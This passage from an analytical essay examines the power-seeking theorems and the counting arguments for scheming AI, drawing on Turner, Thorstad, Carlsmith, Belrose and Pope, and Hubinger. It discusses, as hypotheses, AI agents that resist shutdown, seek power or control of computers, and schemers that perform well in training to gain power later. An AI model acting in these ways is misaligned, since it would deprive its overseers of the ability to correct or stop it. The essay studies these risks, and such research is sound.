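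Turner illustrated the argument in 2022 with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update to the robot's network, which is processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the update strengthens the computations that deal with them. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to do so again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that.

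Turner disputed the common reply that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

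### Reward and learned objectives

The two-action example proves that the training reward isn't automatically what the trained agent pursues. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a response to Turner, makes the same narrow claim, that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily result in a system that acts to maximise the reward function. Turner went further in 2022, predicting that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. This prediction doesn't follow from the update formula.

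A standard example from research on meta-learning shows why. The agent again chooses between two actions, but its network has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input. During training, the better action changes from time to time. Engineers then freeze the parameters and swap the rewards. The network repeats its old choice perhaps five times without reward, then switches to the other action. The update rule was the same as before, and reward still only scaled the updates. But because the network's design and training tasks were different, training produced a network that keeps track of reward and changes its behaviour to get more.

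Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent was already thinking about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that it would know nothing about reward at that stage. By 2025 he recognised that language models learn about reward in pretraining, so later updates can strengthen reasoning that refers to it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

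He has also specified what would prove him wrong. Across varied tasks, the system would have to prefer getting reward to completing the task in more than 70% of cases where it could do only one. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and do all this without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it. A model that hardcodes the expected answers to pass a test wouldn't count, because it has only found an unintended way to do what the test checks.

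Even if Turner's prediction is right, it doesn't make the theorems irrelevant. They would be irrelevant only if trained agents had no objective resembling a reward function, meaning anything that ranks states of the world and steers the agent towards the better ones. A robot that has come to care about clean floors rather than reward still ranks states of the world, and it can't clean anything while it is switched off.

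Turner's own argument relies on this. To explain why an intelligent robot wouldn't press its reward button, he wrote that it would foresee that pressing the button would make it lose interest in rubbish, and the rubbish would then stay where it was. He added that the same reasoning holds for most goals because of instrumental convergence. Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with prompting his rethink, said that such an AI would probably want control of the button, to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

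The update formula therefore undermines forecasts that treat the training reward as the agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar don't make that assumption, since their agent may have any goal that fits its behaviour in training. A critic who wants to answer them has to argue that training seldom produces goals of this form, or produces only a narrow range of them. Ngo's rule-following agents would be an example, but he offered them as a hypothetical.

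### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the theorems without relying on the details of gradient updates. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* revises a 2024 working paper in which he set out five challenges. One was that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. He argued that if every good reward function has many bad rearrangements, we learn at most that designers should use some judgment. Another, the "wise fool problem", was that the models assume an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but represent its mind with simple tools from reinforcement learning.

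The 2026 version has three objections. One replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. In the other two, premise shifting and motivational inertness, Thorstad questions what the theorems imply about the agents people will build.

The premise-shifting objection is that the theorems reach a different conclusion from the one an argument for catastrophe needs. That argument needs the premise that many intelligent agents will pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad sees shutdown avoidance as a later step in the argument, which answers the objection that people could switch off an agent trying to disempower them but doesn't show that any agent would try.

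Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. One is to argue that agents will take resources to keep their options open. But an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, just as Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank. The other is to cite the theorems about POWER, but POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent might seek it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

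This is a good reason not to read a theorem about shutdown as a theorem about domination. But Thorstad understates the importance of shutdown avoidance. He describes it as a claim about agents whose goals would disempower humanity, while the 2021 result covers reward functions of every kind. Harmless goals can also favour staying switched on. Operators need to be able to stop a system that is making ordinary mistakes, so resistance to shutdown would be a problem even in an agent whose only goal was to save whales.

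Motivational inertness is the more fundamental objection. Thorstad returns to the 2021 paper's running example, where an agent can shut down, go left to L1 and L2, or go right to R1 and R2. If the agent values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the fork and the corridors at 0, it shuts down. It goes right if we swap the values of shutdown and R2, or left if we instead swap those of shutdown and L1.

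There are 1,680 ways to assign these values to the eight states. For an agent that maximises average reward, staying on is strictly better in 1,210 of them (72%) and shutting down is strictly better in 321 (19%), with ties in the rest. Thorstad objects that the agent acts on the values it has, so we can't infer what it will do from facts about rearranged values.

The count might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearrangements. In that case it would be lucky to have values that favour shutdown, and developers who trained many such agents should expect most of them to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading of Turner and colleagues' concern, but he rejects the concern with an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rather rob her, but it isn't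 plausible that he could easily have become that person.

He then adds blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500. The four values can be assigned to the options in 24 ways, and 18 of these give a crime the highest value. The proportion is the same as in the opening example about shutdown, yet nobody would conclude that a person with these four options has a 75% chance of choosing a crime.

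The example shows that a share of rearrangements isn't a probability. It is a weaker guide to what training will produce, because we already know that most people don't grow up to rob old ladies, while it is disputed whether training shapes an agent's values as reliably. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and not act on it. His 2024 paper separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence from existing systems for moral understanding, but on motivation he mainly asks his opponents for an argument.

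The 2026 paper also includes a small test in which Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat answer is decent evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task.

The alternatives to shutdown are also seldom as repugnant as robbery. An agent told to stop halfway through a job has to choose between stopping and finishing, and its training has probably rewarded finishing many times. A small change in training might reverse its preference. In such cases, the rearranged values may be much closer to the actual ones than they are in Thorstad's example.

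### Convergence and capability

Before he changed his mind, Turner defended studying optimal policies by pointing out that some training algorithms provably converge to them. He argued that if a design is unsafe at the optimum, anyone who expects it to be safe in practice should have a strong explanation.

The proofs cover tabular methods, which store separate numbers for each state. In value iteration, for example, a large reward in one state raises the stored values of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, until the values stop changing. The agent can then reach the reward from any state by moving towards higher values. Turner admitted at the time that nobody uses tabular methods for serious applications. Ngo replied that almost none of the guarantees hold when a neural network has to generalise across states.

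Turner later added that an agent in the real world can't explore enough for such guarantees to apply, because a robot that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself. If a person's learning were bound to converge on the most rewarding behaviour, and cocaine were rewarding enough, they would end up crossing the world to get it, but people can avoid this by never trying it.

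In the two-action example, however, gradient training does converge. With enough steps, the agent almost always takes the action with the higher reward, and training it on swapped rewards reverses its choice, as Turner and Tadepalli's condition requires. So the theorems can describe the results of gradient training for choices that an agent makes repeatedly during training, if it explores the alternatives, but a real opportunity to escape permanent shutdown is unlikely to be one of those choices.

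One of Turner's critics argued that the failure of the guarantees should not reassure us. If an AI would be misaligned even when learning worked perfectly, imperfect learning is unlikely to make it aligned and leave it capable. The critic compared expecting this to hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon because of errors in our equations. The warning is fair for a reward function whose optimal policy is known to be dangerous, but the theorems don't identify such a function, because they count rearrangements and leave open which one developers will use. The departures from optimality are also systematic rather than random. Pretraining on human text, for instance, pushes an agent's behaviour in particular directions, which may be better or worse than the optimum.

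A stronger reply is that an agent can avoid shutdown without being optimal, because it only has to find one alternative that it prefers. Turner once made this point with chess, saying that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move but could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. In the earlier case with 99 alternatives to shutdown, where all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, an agent that can reach all 99 finds something better than shutdown 99% of the time, and one that knows how to reach only nine still does so 90% of the time.

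This largely answers the complaint that real agents are never optimal, but it doesn't show that they have goals of the right kind. Becoming more capable doesn't guarantee that they will. Ngo's example was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar wasn't going to take over the world. A program can become much better at its training task without acquiring preferences about anything else.

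Turner's 2022 argument concerned training methods that don't build in planning, but capable agents may also plan explicitly. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a trained network to evaluate the positions it reaches. A critic argued that such a program does maximise its reward, because with enough search it corrects the network's mistakes and finds the winning moves. Turner replied that the trained network contributes most of the program's skill, so reward still isn't the main thing the program optimises. He accepted that this conclusion would change if most of the skill came from searching directly for reward. Either way, a program that searches for winning positions is choosing among outcomes, as the agents in the theorems do.

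### Agents trained for autonomy

Turner limited his 2024 claim to pretraining followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. He found it implausible that scaling this up would produce a "schemer", a model that hides its own goals until it can act on them. He explicitly set aside cases where developers deliberately train an AI to be agentic and autonomous.

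A reader asked Turner about one such case, in which a model undergoes very long reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards for outcomes, until it pursues specific outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He wrote that training for agency might well produce agency, and that it might be broad in scope, but he still didn't think it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

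Developers of leading systems now use reinforcement learning much more like the kind the reader described, including on long tasks with tools, so Turner's reassurance about lightly trained language models doesn't cover the resulting agents. His criticism of counting still applies to them. Most functions that fit a set of training examples fail on new ones, yet trained networks often generalise well, so what most possible systems would do is a poor guide to what training finds. Training for autonomy matters instead because it makes agents more likely to steer towards outcomes over many steps, as the theorems assume.

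Critics also questioned how much follows when a counting argument fails. Turner wrote that the probability of scheming falls sharply without the argument, but that is true only for someone whose estimate depended heavily on it. One critic asked where Turner's low starting probability came from. Another reader agreed that pretraining and light human feedback probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer to 5% than to 0.1% and found that hardly reassuring.

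Turner still thinks the 2022 results are informative about the default incentives of agents that "care about things", such as one that chooses between actions by how many diamonds they lead to. To apply the results to a trained agent, a forecaster would need evidence that it makes decisions this way. As with Bostrom's thesis, the results are useful only when nobody knows the agent's goals in detail, and the forecaster then has to decide how probable each possible goal is.

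## Which distribution over objectives a forecaster should use

A forecaster who has no reason to think any of n possible goals more likely than the others may apply the principle of indifference and give each a probability of 1/n. Tarsney's symmetry condition on random utility functions is one version of this principle, and anyone who turns a count of reward functions into a probability relies on another.

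The principle works for a die because everyone agrees that there are six possibilities, but there is no agreed list of possible goals. In the opening example, an agent can shut down or enter A, B or C. Two forecasters who know equally little about the agent can give shutdown different probabilities. One who asks which final state the agent likes best has four possibilities and gives shutdown 25%. One who asks whether the agent wants to shut down has two and gives it 50%.

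The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose again that shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step, while A gives 2 per step but takes one extra unrewarded step to reach, so the agent should go to A if its discount factor γ is above one half. If we know only that γ lies between 0 and 0.99, and treat all values as equally likely, the chance that it goes to A is 49%. But we can also describe exactly the same agents by their time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which runs from 1 to 100 steps. If we treat all horizons as equally likely, the chance is 99%, because only horizons shorter than two steps make shutdown the better choice.

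Equal weights are justified when some process produces them. Beal and Smith tested chess programs that assigned random values to the positions they looked ahead to. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat versions that didn't, although the values had nothing to do with chess. A move that leads to many positions is more likely to lead to the one with the highest random value, so the program tended to keep many moves available, which is also good chess strategy. The theorems count options in the same way. Equal weights are indisputable in the chess case because the program drew the values at random, but no comparable process draws the goals of a trained agent.

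### Dividing up the states

Suppose the model has m shutdown states instead of one, plus k alternatives, and the agent can settle in any of them. If all the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability

m/(k + m)

With m = 1 this is the earlier 1/(k + 1), which is 25% for k = 3. If we split shutdown into 97 states that differ only in some trivial detail, it rises to 97%. If we instead leave shutdown whole and split A, B and C into 33 states each, it falls to 1%, even though the agent's situation is the same in all three cases.

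Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling, but later argued that they don't. Developers choose what an agent observes and which actions it can take, and these choices, together with the environment, determine the states. For example, we can look at how Pac-Man's program encodes the "game over" screen and see that the screen isn't an astronomical number of different states. A critic replied that this only moves the subjective judgement to the choice of encoding. Turner answered that a forecaster should combine what is known about the environment, the likely design of the agent, and the likely reward functions given that design.

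This settles which differences a reward function could depend on, but it doesn't imply that an agent's objective is equally likely to depend on each one. A camera facing a window would record thousands of different images after the agent shut down, but the agent's objective is unlikely to value each image independently of the others.

### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad bases an objection on this problem. He replaces the shutdown state in the 2021 running example with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The agent only does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem then implies that at least as many reward functions favour Dreamland as favour either room. With 97 Dreamland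 states and three final states outside, the formula above gives Dreamland 97%.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because developers only have to teach their agents about Dreamland. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. An agent that treats a network of states as one option would presumably behave much the same whether shutdown was one state or many, so we can't infer much about its choice from the number of shutdown states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer.

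I think a defender's best reply is to count only the differences between states that matter to plausible goals. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, or a cure for a disease. Its success depends on what it does outside Dreamland but not on which sheep it counts inside, so all of Dreamland is one outcome for this agent, and Dreamland's share returns to 25%. The reply works, but it relies on a premise about what agents care about that isn't part of the theorems. A forecaster who is 90% confident that the agent sees Dreamland as one outcome, and otherwise expects 97 independent values, should put the chance that the agent goes there at 32%.

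The easy fix also depends on Dreamland being secure. A real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could switch off, so an agent that preferred being in Dreamland might still want to control the power supply.

### Designers who favour shutdown

Designers don't draw rewards at random from the orbits that Turner and colleagues count. Turner compared the theorems to a proof about Minesweeper, a game the player loses by uncovering a mine. The proof shows that, for every square, either it or its mirror image hides a mine. A player who has some idea where the mines are can still do much better than chance.

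A simple model shows how much a designer's influence could matter. Suppose the rewards of k alternatives are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward for shutdown is another such draw plus a bonus b, between 0 and 1. With probability b, the shutdown reward is above 1 and beats everything. Otherwise it is some number x between b and 1, which beats all k alternatives with probability xᵏ. Adding up these cases, shutdown is best with probability

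b + (1 − bᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1)

| Bonus | 3 alternatives | 99 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 91% |

The probability that shutdown is best never falls below b, however many alternatives we add. This result depends on the uniform distribution, which caps the alternatives' rewards. If we instead use a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, with the same standard deviation, shutdown is best with probability w/(w + k), where w is about 9.2 for a bonus of 0.5. With 99 alternatives this is 9% instead of 51%, and with 9,999 it is below 0.1% instead of 50%. Among enough alternatives, one will almost certainly have a reward high enough to beat shutdown despite the bonus. A forecaster therefore needs to know how extreme an agent's preferences can be, as well as how hard its designers tried.

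The model covers only the specified reward and leaves out the learned objective. It also treats shutdown as something to reward in all circumstances, but an agent that always switches itself off is useless. Designers want an agent that stops when asked and otherwise carries on, which is harder to specify and test.

Designers' mistakes are missing too. Suppose designers make shutdown the best option, but one time in ten an error scrambles all the rewards at random. With 99 alternatives, shutdown is then best with probability 90.1%, and the count over rearrangements contributes only 0.1 percentage points of that. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random scrambles. The designers of the boat-racing system mentioned earlier rewarded points, a related goal that is easier to measure, instead of winning. Whether a mistake of this kind favours avoiding shutdown depends on the particular substitute.

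### Rewards based on features

Turner discussed realistic objectives in a later essay. Developers reward things they can measure, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, touchdowns in football or a solved Rubik's cube. These rewards depend on a few features of a state. Rearranging them among individual states usually gives one state a high value and a nearly identical state a low one, with no statable rule behind the difference. The set of plausible reward functions is therefore not closed under permutation, so rearranging a plausible function, as the theorems do, can produce an implausible one.

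The tendency still holds if the features themselves have symmetries. In Turner's gridworld, an agent that maximises average reward starts on a plain square. If it goes left, it can settle on another plain square or on a triangle. If it goes right, it can settle on a plain square, a circle or a star.

Suppose each square has its own reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Setting aside the starting square, there are five places to settle, and the best is on the right 60% of the time. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, so plain squares give 0. If the three shapes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the agent goes left only when the triangle is worth 3, which happens in two of the six possible orders. The share of rewards that favour going right rises from 60% to two thirds, so restricting the rewards to realistic ones strengthens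 the tendency. But if all three shapes have negative values, a plain square is best and neither side has an advantage.

In another version, the reward is a times the agent's horizontal coordinate plus b times its vertical one. From (0, 0), the agent can go left to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Going right is better when 2a + b is positive, and going left is better when it is negative. When a and b are both −1, the agent goes left, and because the weights are equal, swapping them can't make it go right. So the theorems don't apply, even though the map looks balanced. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, each direction is better half the time, but if we know that both weights are positive, the agent always goes right.

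Turner's test for telling such cases apart is whether relabeling the states and then reading off the features always gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabeling them. If it does, the symmetry between states carries over to the features. Swapping the triangle's square with the circle's square passes the test because it has the same effect as swapping the words "triangle" and "circle".

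Features can also remove the tendency altogether. If a reward function can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, it has only two values to rearrange, and half the arrangements favour death. Turner notes that rewards over individual states in the same environment might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. This is a more extreme version of the disagreement between 50% and 25% at the start of this section.

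Turner also considered an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. He expected it to gather resources and stay in the game if any weight was positive. If all the weights were negative, he expected it to throw its resources away and not try to avoid losing. A reader objected that an agent with a large stock to get rid of might first cripple its opponent to prevent interference. Turner replied that this might be true in other games, and that conclusions should wait until one has looked at the actual game.

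The forecast here comes from knowing which weights developers would choose. Turner admitted that his analysis of the game revealed nothing he couldn't have worked out without the theory. He has since called the essay practically irrelevant to alignment because it treats rewards as goals, though he stands by its narrow technical claims. Its main point still matters for learned objectives, which are also likely to depend on features that the network represents. A forecaster would need to know which features those are.

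### Weighting objectives by simplicity

Another way to avoid counting bizarre objectives is to give simple ones more weight. A standard method gives each reward function a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Turner used the swap to argue that reward functions that favour power must have some weight under this method. A program for a reward function that doesn't favour power becomes a program for one that does if we add a routine that finds and applies the right swap. If the routine takes c bits, the reward functions that favour power together have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the others, which is about a thousandth for c = 10.

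This guarantee is very weak, and a later correction weakened it further. Turner first presented c as independent of the environment, but the routine needs a description of the environment to find the swap. In a complex environment, c is therefore large and the guarantee is almost useless. He thought the true weight of power-seeking functions was probably much higher than the guaranteed minimum, since there are many possible swaps and these functions may also have short programs.

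Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Turner, suggested that swaps give each function that doesn't favour power many power-seeking partners of almost equal simplicity. He withdrew the argument after a critic pointed out that specifying a particular partner takes extra bits. Picking out one of 1,024 partners takes about ten bits, so each is guaranteed only 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all of them together are guaranteed no more than the original has. This cancels the numerical advantage on which the theorems rely.

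The result also depends on the programming language. Suppose there are 100 goals, each rewarding a different final state, and one of those states is shutdown. If the language assigns every state a number of the same length, shutdown gets 1% of the weight. If it has a special word for shutdown and needs seven more bits to specify any other state, shutdown gets 56%. Turner acknowledged that some languages might make it particularly easy to express goals that don't favour power.

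He nevertheless suspected that power-seeking goals might have most of the weight. Simple goals often amount to wanting more of something, and an agent with such a goal usually does better by staying in operation. This argument is reasonable, but it comes from thinking about what simple goals are like, not from the theorems. Whether gradient training favours objectives that are simple in this sense is a separate question about how network parameters map to behaviour.

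### States and whole histories

The forecast changes even more if objectives can depend on the agent's path as well as its final state. Turner illustrated this with an agent that sees a small black-and-white image and changes one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it changes the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect. With a four-pixel image, we can compare this fatal move with changing the second pixel.

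| What the objective can depend on | Possibilities after the fatal move | Possibilities after the safe move | Share favouring the safe move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | About 3 × 10²⁹ | Almost 100% |
| The sequence of images and the agent's own actions | About 3 × 10²⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ | 50% |

The shares assume that each possibility's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. (Turner counts 16 final images, but the agent changes exactly one pixel at every step, so only half of them can appear after 50 steps.) The tendency disappears in the last row, as it did with the log of button presses, because the objective can also rank the actions the agent chooses after it dies.

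Any behaviour is optimal for some objective defined over actions. In Shah's example, a robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to everything else. If we treat all such functions as equally likely, we should expect the agent's behaviour to look random.

This matters for language models because a conversation contains its own history. In a debate about the theorems, a critic described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. No two sequences of messages lead to the same state, so with independent and identically distributed rewards, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed that most reward functions over such states wouldn't favour any particular kind of message. The critic saw this as a flaw in the method, because a capable chatbot whose goal was to get as much of the customer's money as possible might have good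 reason to seize control of computers. Turner replied that this was a claim about one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Both points seem right to me, and together they show that we may learn little from a count over all reward functions about the few that a company would use.

In an exchange with Ngo, Turner agreed that choosing at random among utility functions over entire histories might not produce instrumental convergence. He argued that reward functions have more structure. They usually add up rewards over time and depend on what the agent observes, so there is often a way to keep getting reward, which the agent can use only if it keeps itself safe.

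Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably acquire strong instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. A network that starts with random parameters would more likely get stuck at mediocre behaviour and never form the concept of a goal. He added that people control which rewards they use while developing highly intelligent agents. Turner accepted that the path of training matters. Today's language models fit neither description, because they go through pretraining before reinforcement learning starts.

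Their training also rewards both outcomes, such as passing a software test, and conduct, such as being honest with the user. An objective that combines the two depends on actions, but in a far more orderly way than a random function over histories does. None of the three rows in the table describes it well.

### What could justify a distribution

We can't determine which of these distributions to use by relabelling states. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, we need assumptions about an agent's capacity to learn and its training environment to predict its behaviour from facts about most value functions. We can investigate some of those assumptions.

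Developers' records could show which rewards they specify and what kinds of mistakes they make. A forecaster could then replace the bonus b and the one-in-ten error rate with estimates, and check whether mistakes tend to reward an agent for staying in operation.

Experiments could show which differences an agent responds to. Researchers could offer it one harmless way to stop in some trials and a hundred trivially different ways in others. If the extra options don't make it more likely to stop, we should count all hundred as one option. The same method would show whether the agent cares about the record of its actions or only about results, though an agent that recognised the test might behave differently outside it.

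The most direct evidence would come from training many agents with different random starting points and a range of plausible rewards, then recording how many avoid shutdown in new situations. If five out of a hundred did, that figure would be a better basis for a forecast than 18 in 24, because the training process would have produced the sample. It would apply to a new agent only to the extent that the new agent's training resembled that of the agents sampled.

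## What gradient training selects from

A forecaster who has chosen a distribution over objectives still has to relate it to training. Gradient steps adjust a network's parameters, and very different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. If vastly more parameter settings produce one behaviour than another, training may produce it far more often, regardless of how many goals or reward functions correspond to each.

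Researchers have debated this mostly in connection with a relative of the power-seeking theorems, the counting argument for schemers.

### The counting argument for schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether ordinary training might produce a schemer, which in his sense performs well in training because this will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. He assumed that the model pursues goals and was mainly interested in models that understand that they are in training. In his example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Four kinds of model would score highly:

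- one that wants gold coins
- one that wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins in training, such as round gold objects
- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins as a means to it.

The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals. The schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, and almost any such goal would lead it to collect the same coins. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of the other kinds. Under what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer. Like Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown, the argument covers only possibilities that fit the training, and it requires something like a uniform draw to turn the count into a probability.

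Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version. He points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but this doesn't make cars hard to build. He also imagines predicting where Bob went for dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob might strongly prefer one cuisine, the number of restaurants is weak evidence of his choice. Training might likewise favour one kind of model as a whole, however many models there are of other kinds.

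Gradient training may easily overcome even an enormous numerical advantage for goals that lead to scheming. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ goals lead to scheming for every one that doesn't. If each gradient step favours non-schemers by a factor of two, 100 steps cancel that advantage. If each step favours them by only 1%, it takes about 7,000 steps. Carlsmith thinks a very large training run might well have more than a million.

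But the gradient steps do have to favour non-schemers. A schemer that collects exactly the same coins as a non-schemer gets the same reward. Training can then separate the two only if scheming puts the model at a disadvantage, for example by using up computation to work out how to play along, or if the training method tends towards one of them for some other reason. Researchers call this second kind of tendency an inductive bias.

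Carlsmith is moved by the "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain well why training would avoid them. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. The number of goals still plays some part in it, because he wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model behaves well so that its developers get pay rises. He also wonders whether he takes scheming seriously partly because the people around him do.

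Both versions assume that scheming would work, but the researcher Katja Grace pointed out a difficulty. If a schemer behaves the same in training whatever it ultimately wants, nothing in training holds its goal in place, and the goal may drift, for example from making paperclips to making staples. The model then has less reason to scheme, since the goal that benefits may not be the one it has now. This objection gets stronger as the number of goals that lead to scheming grows, and the counting argument relies on that number being large.

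### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered the strict argument with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. They observed that a network has to implement a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitted network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the strict argument's reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

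Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums (0 to 19,998). The number of functions that assign a sum to every problem is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has 430,100,829 digits. The training set contains 992 problems, and the number of functions that answer all of them correctly has 430,096,562 digits.

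Belrose and Pope reported that, of the functions that fit the training data, the share that get more than half of the other addition problems right was too small for their software to calculate. Logarithms give an estimate of about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. If training picked uniformly from these functions, it would almost certainly never find a network that can add, but the networks in the experiment they cite did generalise to new problems.

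Networks can't represent some of the bad functions, but they can represent plenty of others that fail. Writing down one of the functions in the example takes about 179 megabytes, so a network with fewer than about 45 million 32-bit parameters can't represent most of them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training in the same setting reached 98.5%, and the poisoned networks were often close to the ordinary one in parameter space.

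The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more bad functions. However, Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalise better, as long as engineers adjust the training settings to the width.

### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made his own counting argument for scheming, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or parameter settings that implement them. Many parameter settings can implement the same function, and a simple function has more of them because it leaves more of the network free to vary without changing what the network does.

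Suppose a program is stored in exactly 1,000 bits, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. If a rule for addition needs 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain it. If a table of the training answers needs 600 bits, 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain the table. That count includes every way the other 400 bits could determine the answers to new problems. The settings with the rule outnumber those with the table by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, even though far more functions agree with the table than with the rule.

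So a counting argument needn't predict overfitting. Hubinger's reply rebuts the general claim that counting is unsound for neural networks. But it doesn't justify the strict argument as it stands, because that argument relies on counting goals, and nobody has shown that each goal takes up a similar share of the parameter settings. When critics pressed him on this, Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks, but that we don't understand them well enough to do so effectively.

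In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes explained how such a count might still favour schemers. A program needs extra bits to specify a particular goal. It can be shorter if it instead takes whatever goal happens to be in memory, and the resulting agent still scores well if it is clever enough to act as if it had the intended goal.

Suppose specifying the goal developers want takes 20 bits, and nearly every other setting of those bits gives a goal that would lead to scheming. Suppose also that a schemer needs s extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training. The ratio of schemers to non-schemers is about 2²⁰⁻ˢ. If s is 10, schemers are about a thousand times as common as non-schemers, and if s is 30, non-schemers are about a thousand times as common as schemers.

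The remaining disagreement is about s. Byrnes argued that a very capable system will have learned to plan and deceive anyway, so scheming would require almost no extra machinery. But he accepted that deception takes more computation to run than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its false story. He thought this might be negligible evidence against scheming, while Carlsmith considers it plausible that training would avoid scheming even if doing so had substantial disadvantages.

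Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much from having simpler goals. He supposes that a trillion-parameter model represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, and uses at most 1% of its parameters to do so. Each concept then takes at most a millionth of the model's capacity. A capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand the world, so making one of them its goal may take very little extra capacity.

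This objection works well against one form of the simplicity argument, in which a simpler goal frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward. Saving 20 bits in a model with a trillion parameters would not noticeably change its reward. The objection is weaker if training finds solutions in proportion to the number of parameter settings that implement them. Each bit saved then doubles a solution's share of parameter settings, so saving 20 bits multiplies that share by about a million.

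### What the overfitting parallel shows about scheming

Another reader replied that overfitting was a real problem until engineers learned to avoid it, and that nobody yet has similar methods for preventing scheming. The history partly supports this, since people developed today's architectures and training settings by trial and error. But the remedies for overfitting explain less than the reply suggests. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which networks generalised well without the usual remedies, such as stopping training early or penalising large parameters. The same kind of network can also memorise images with random labels without taking much longer. So it can overfit, but usually doesn't when the labels follow a pattern.

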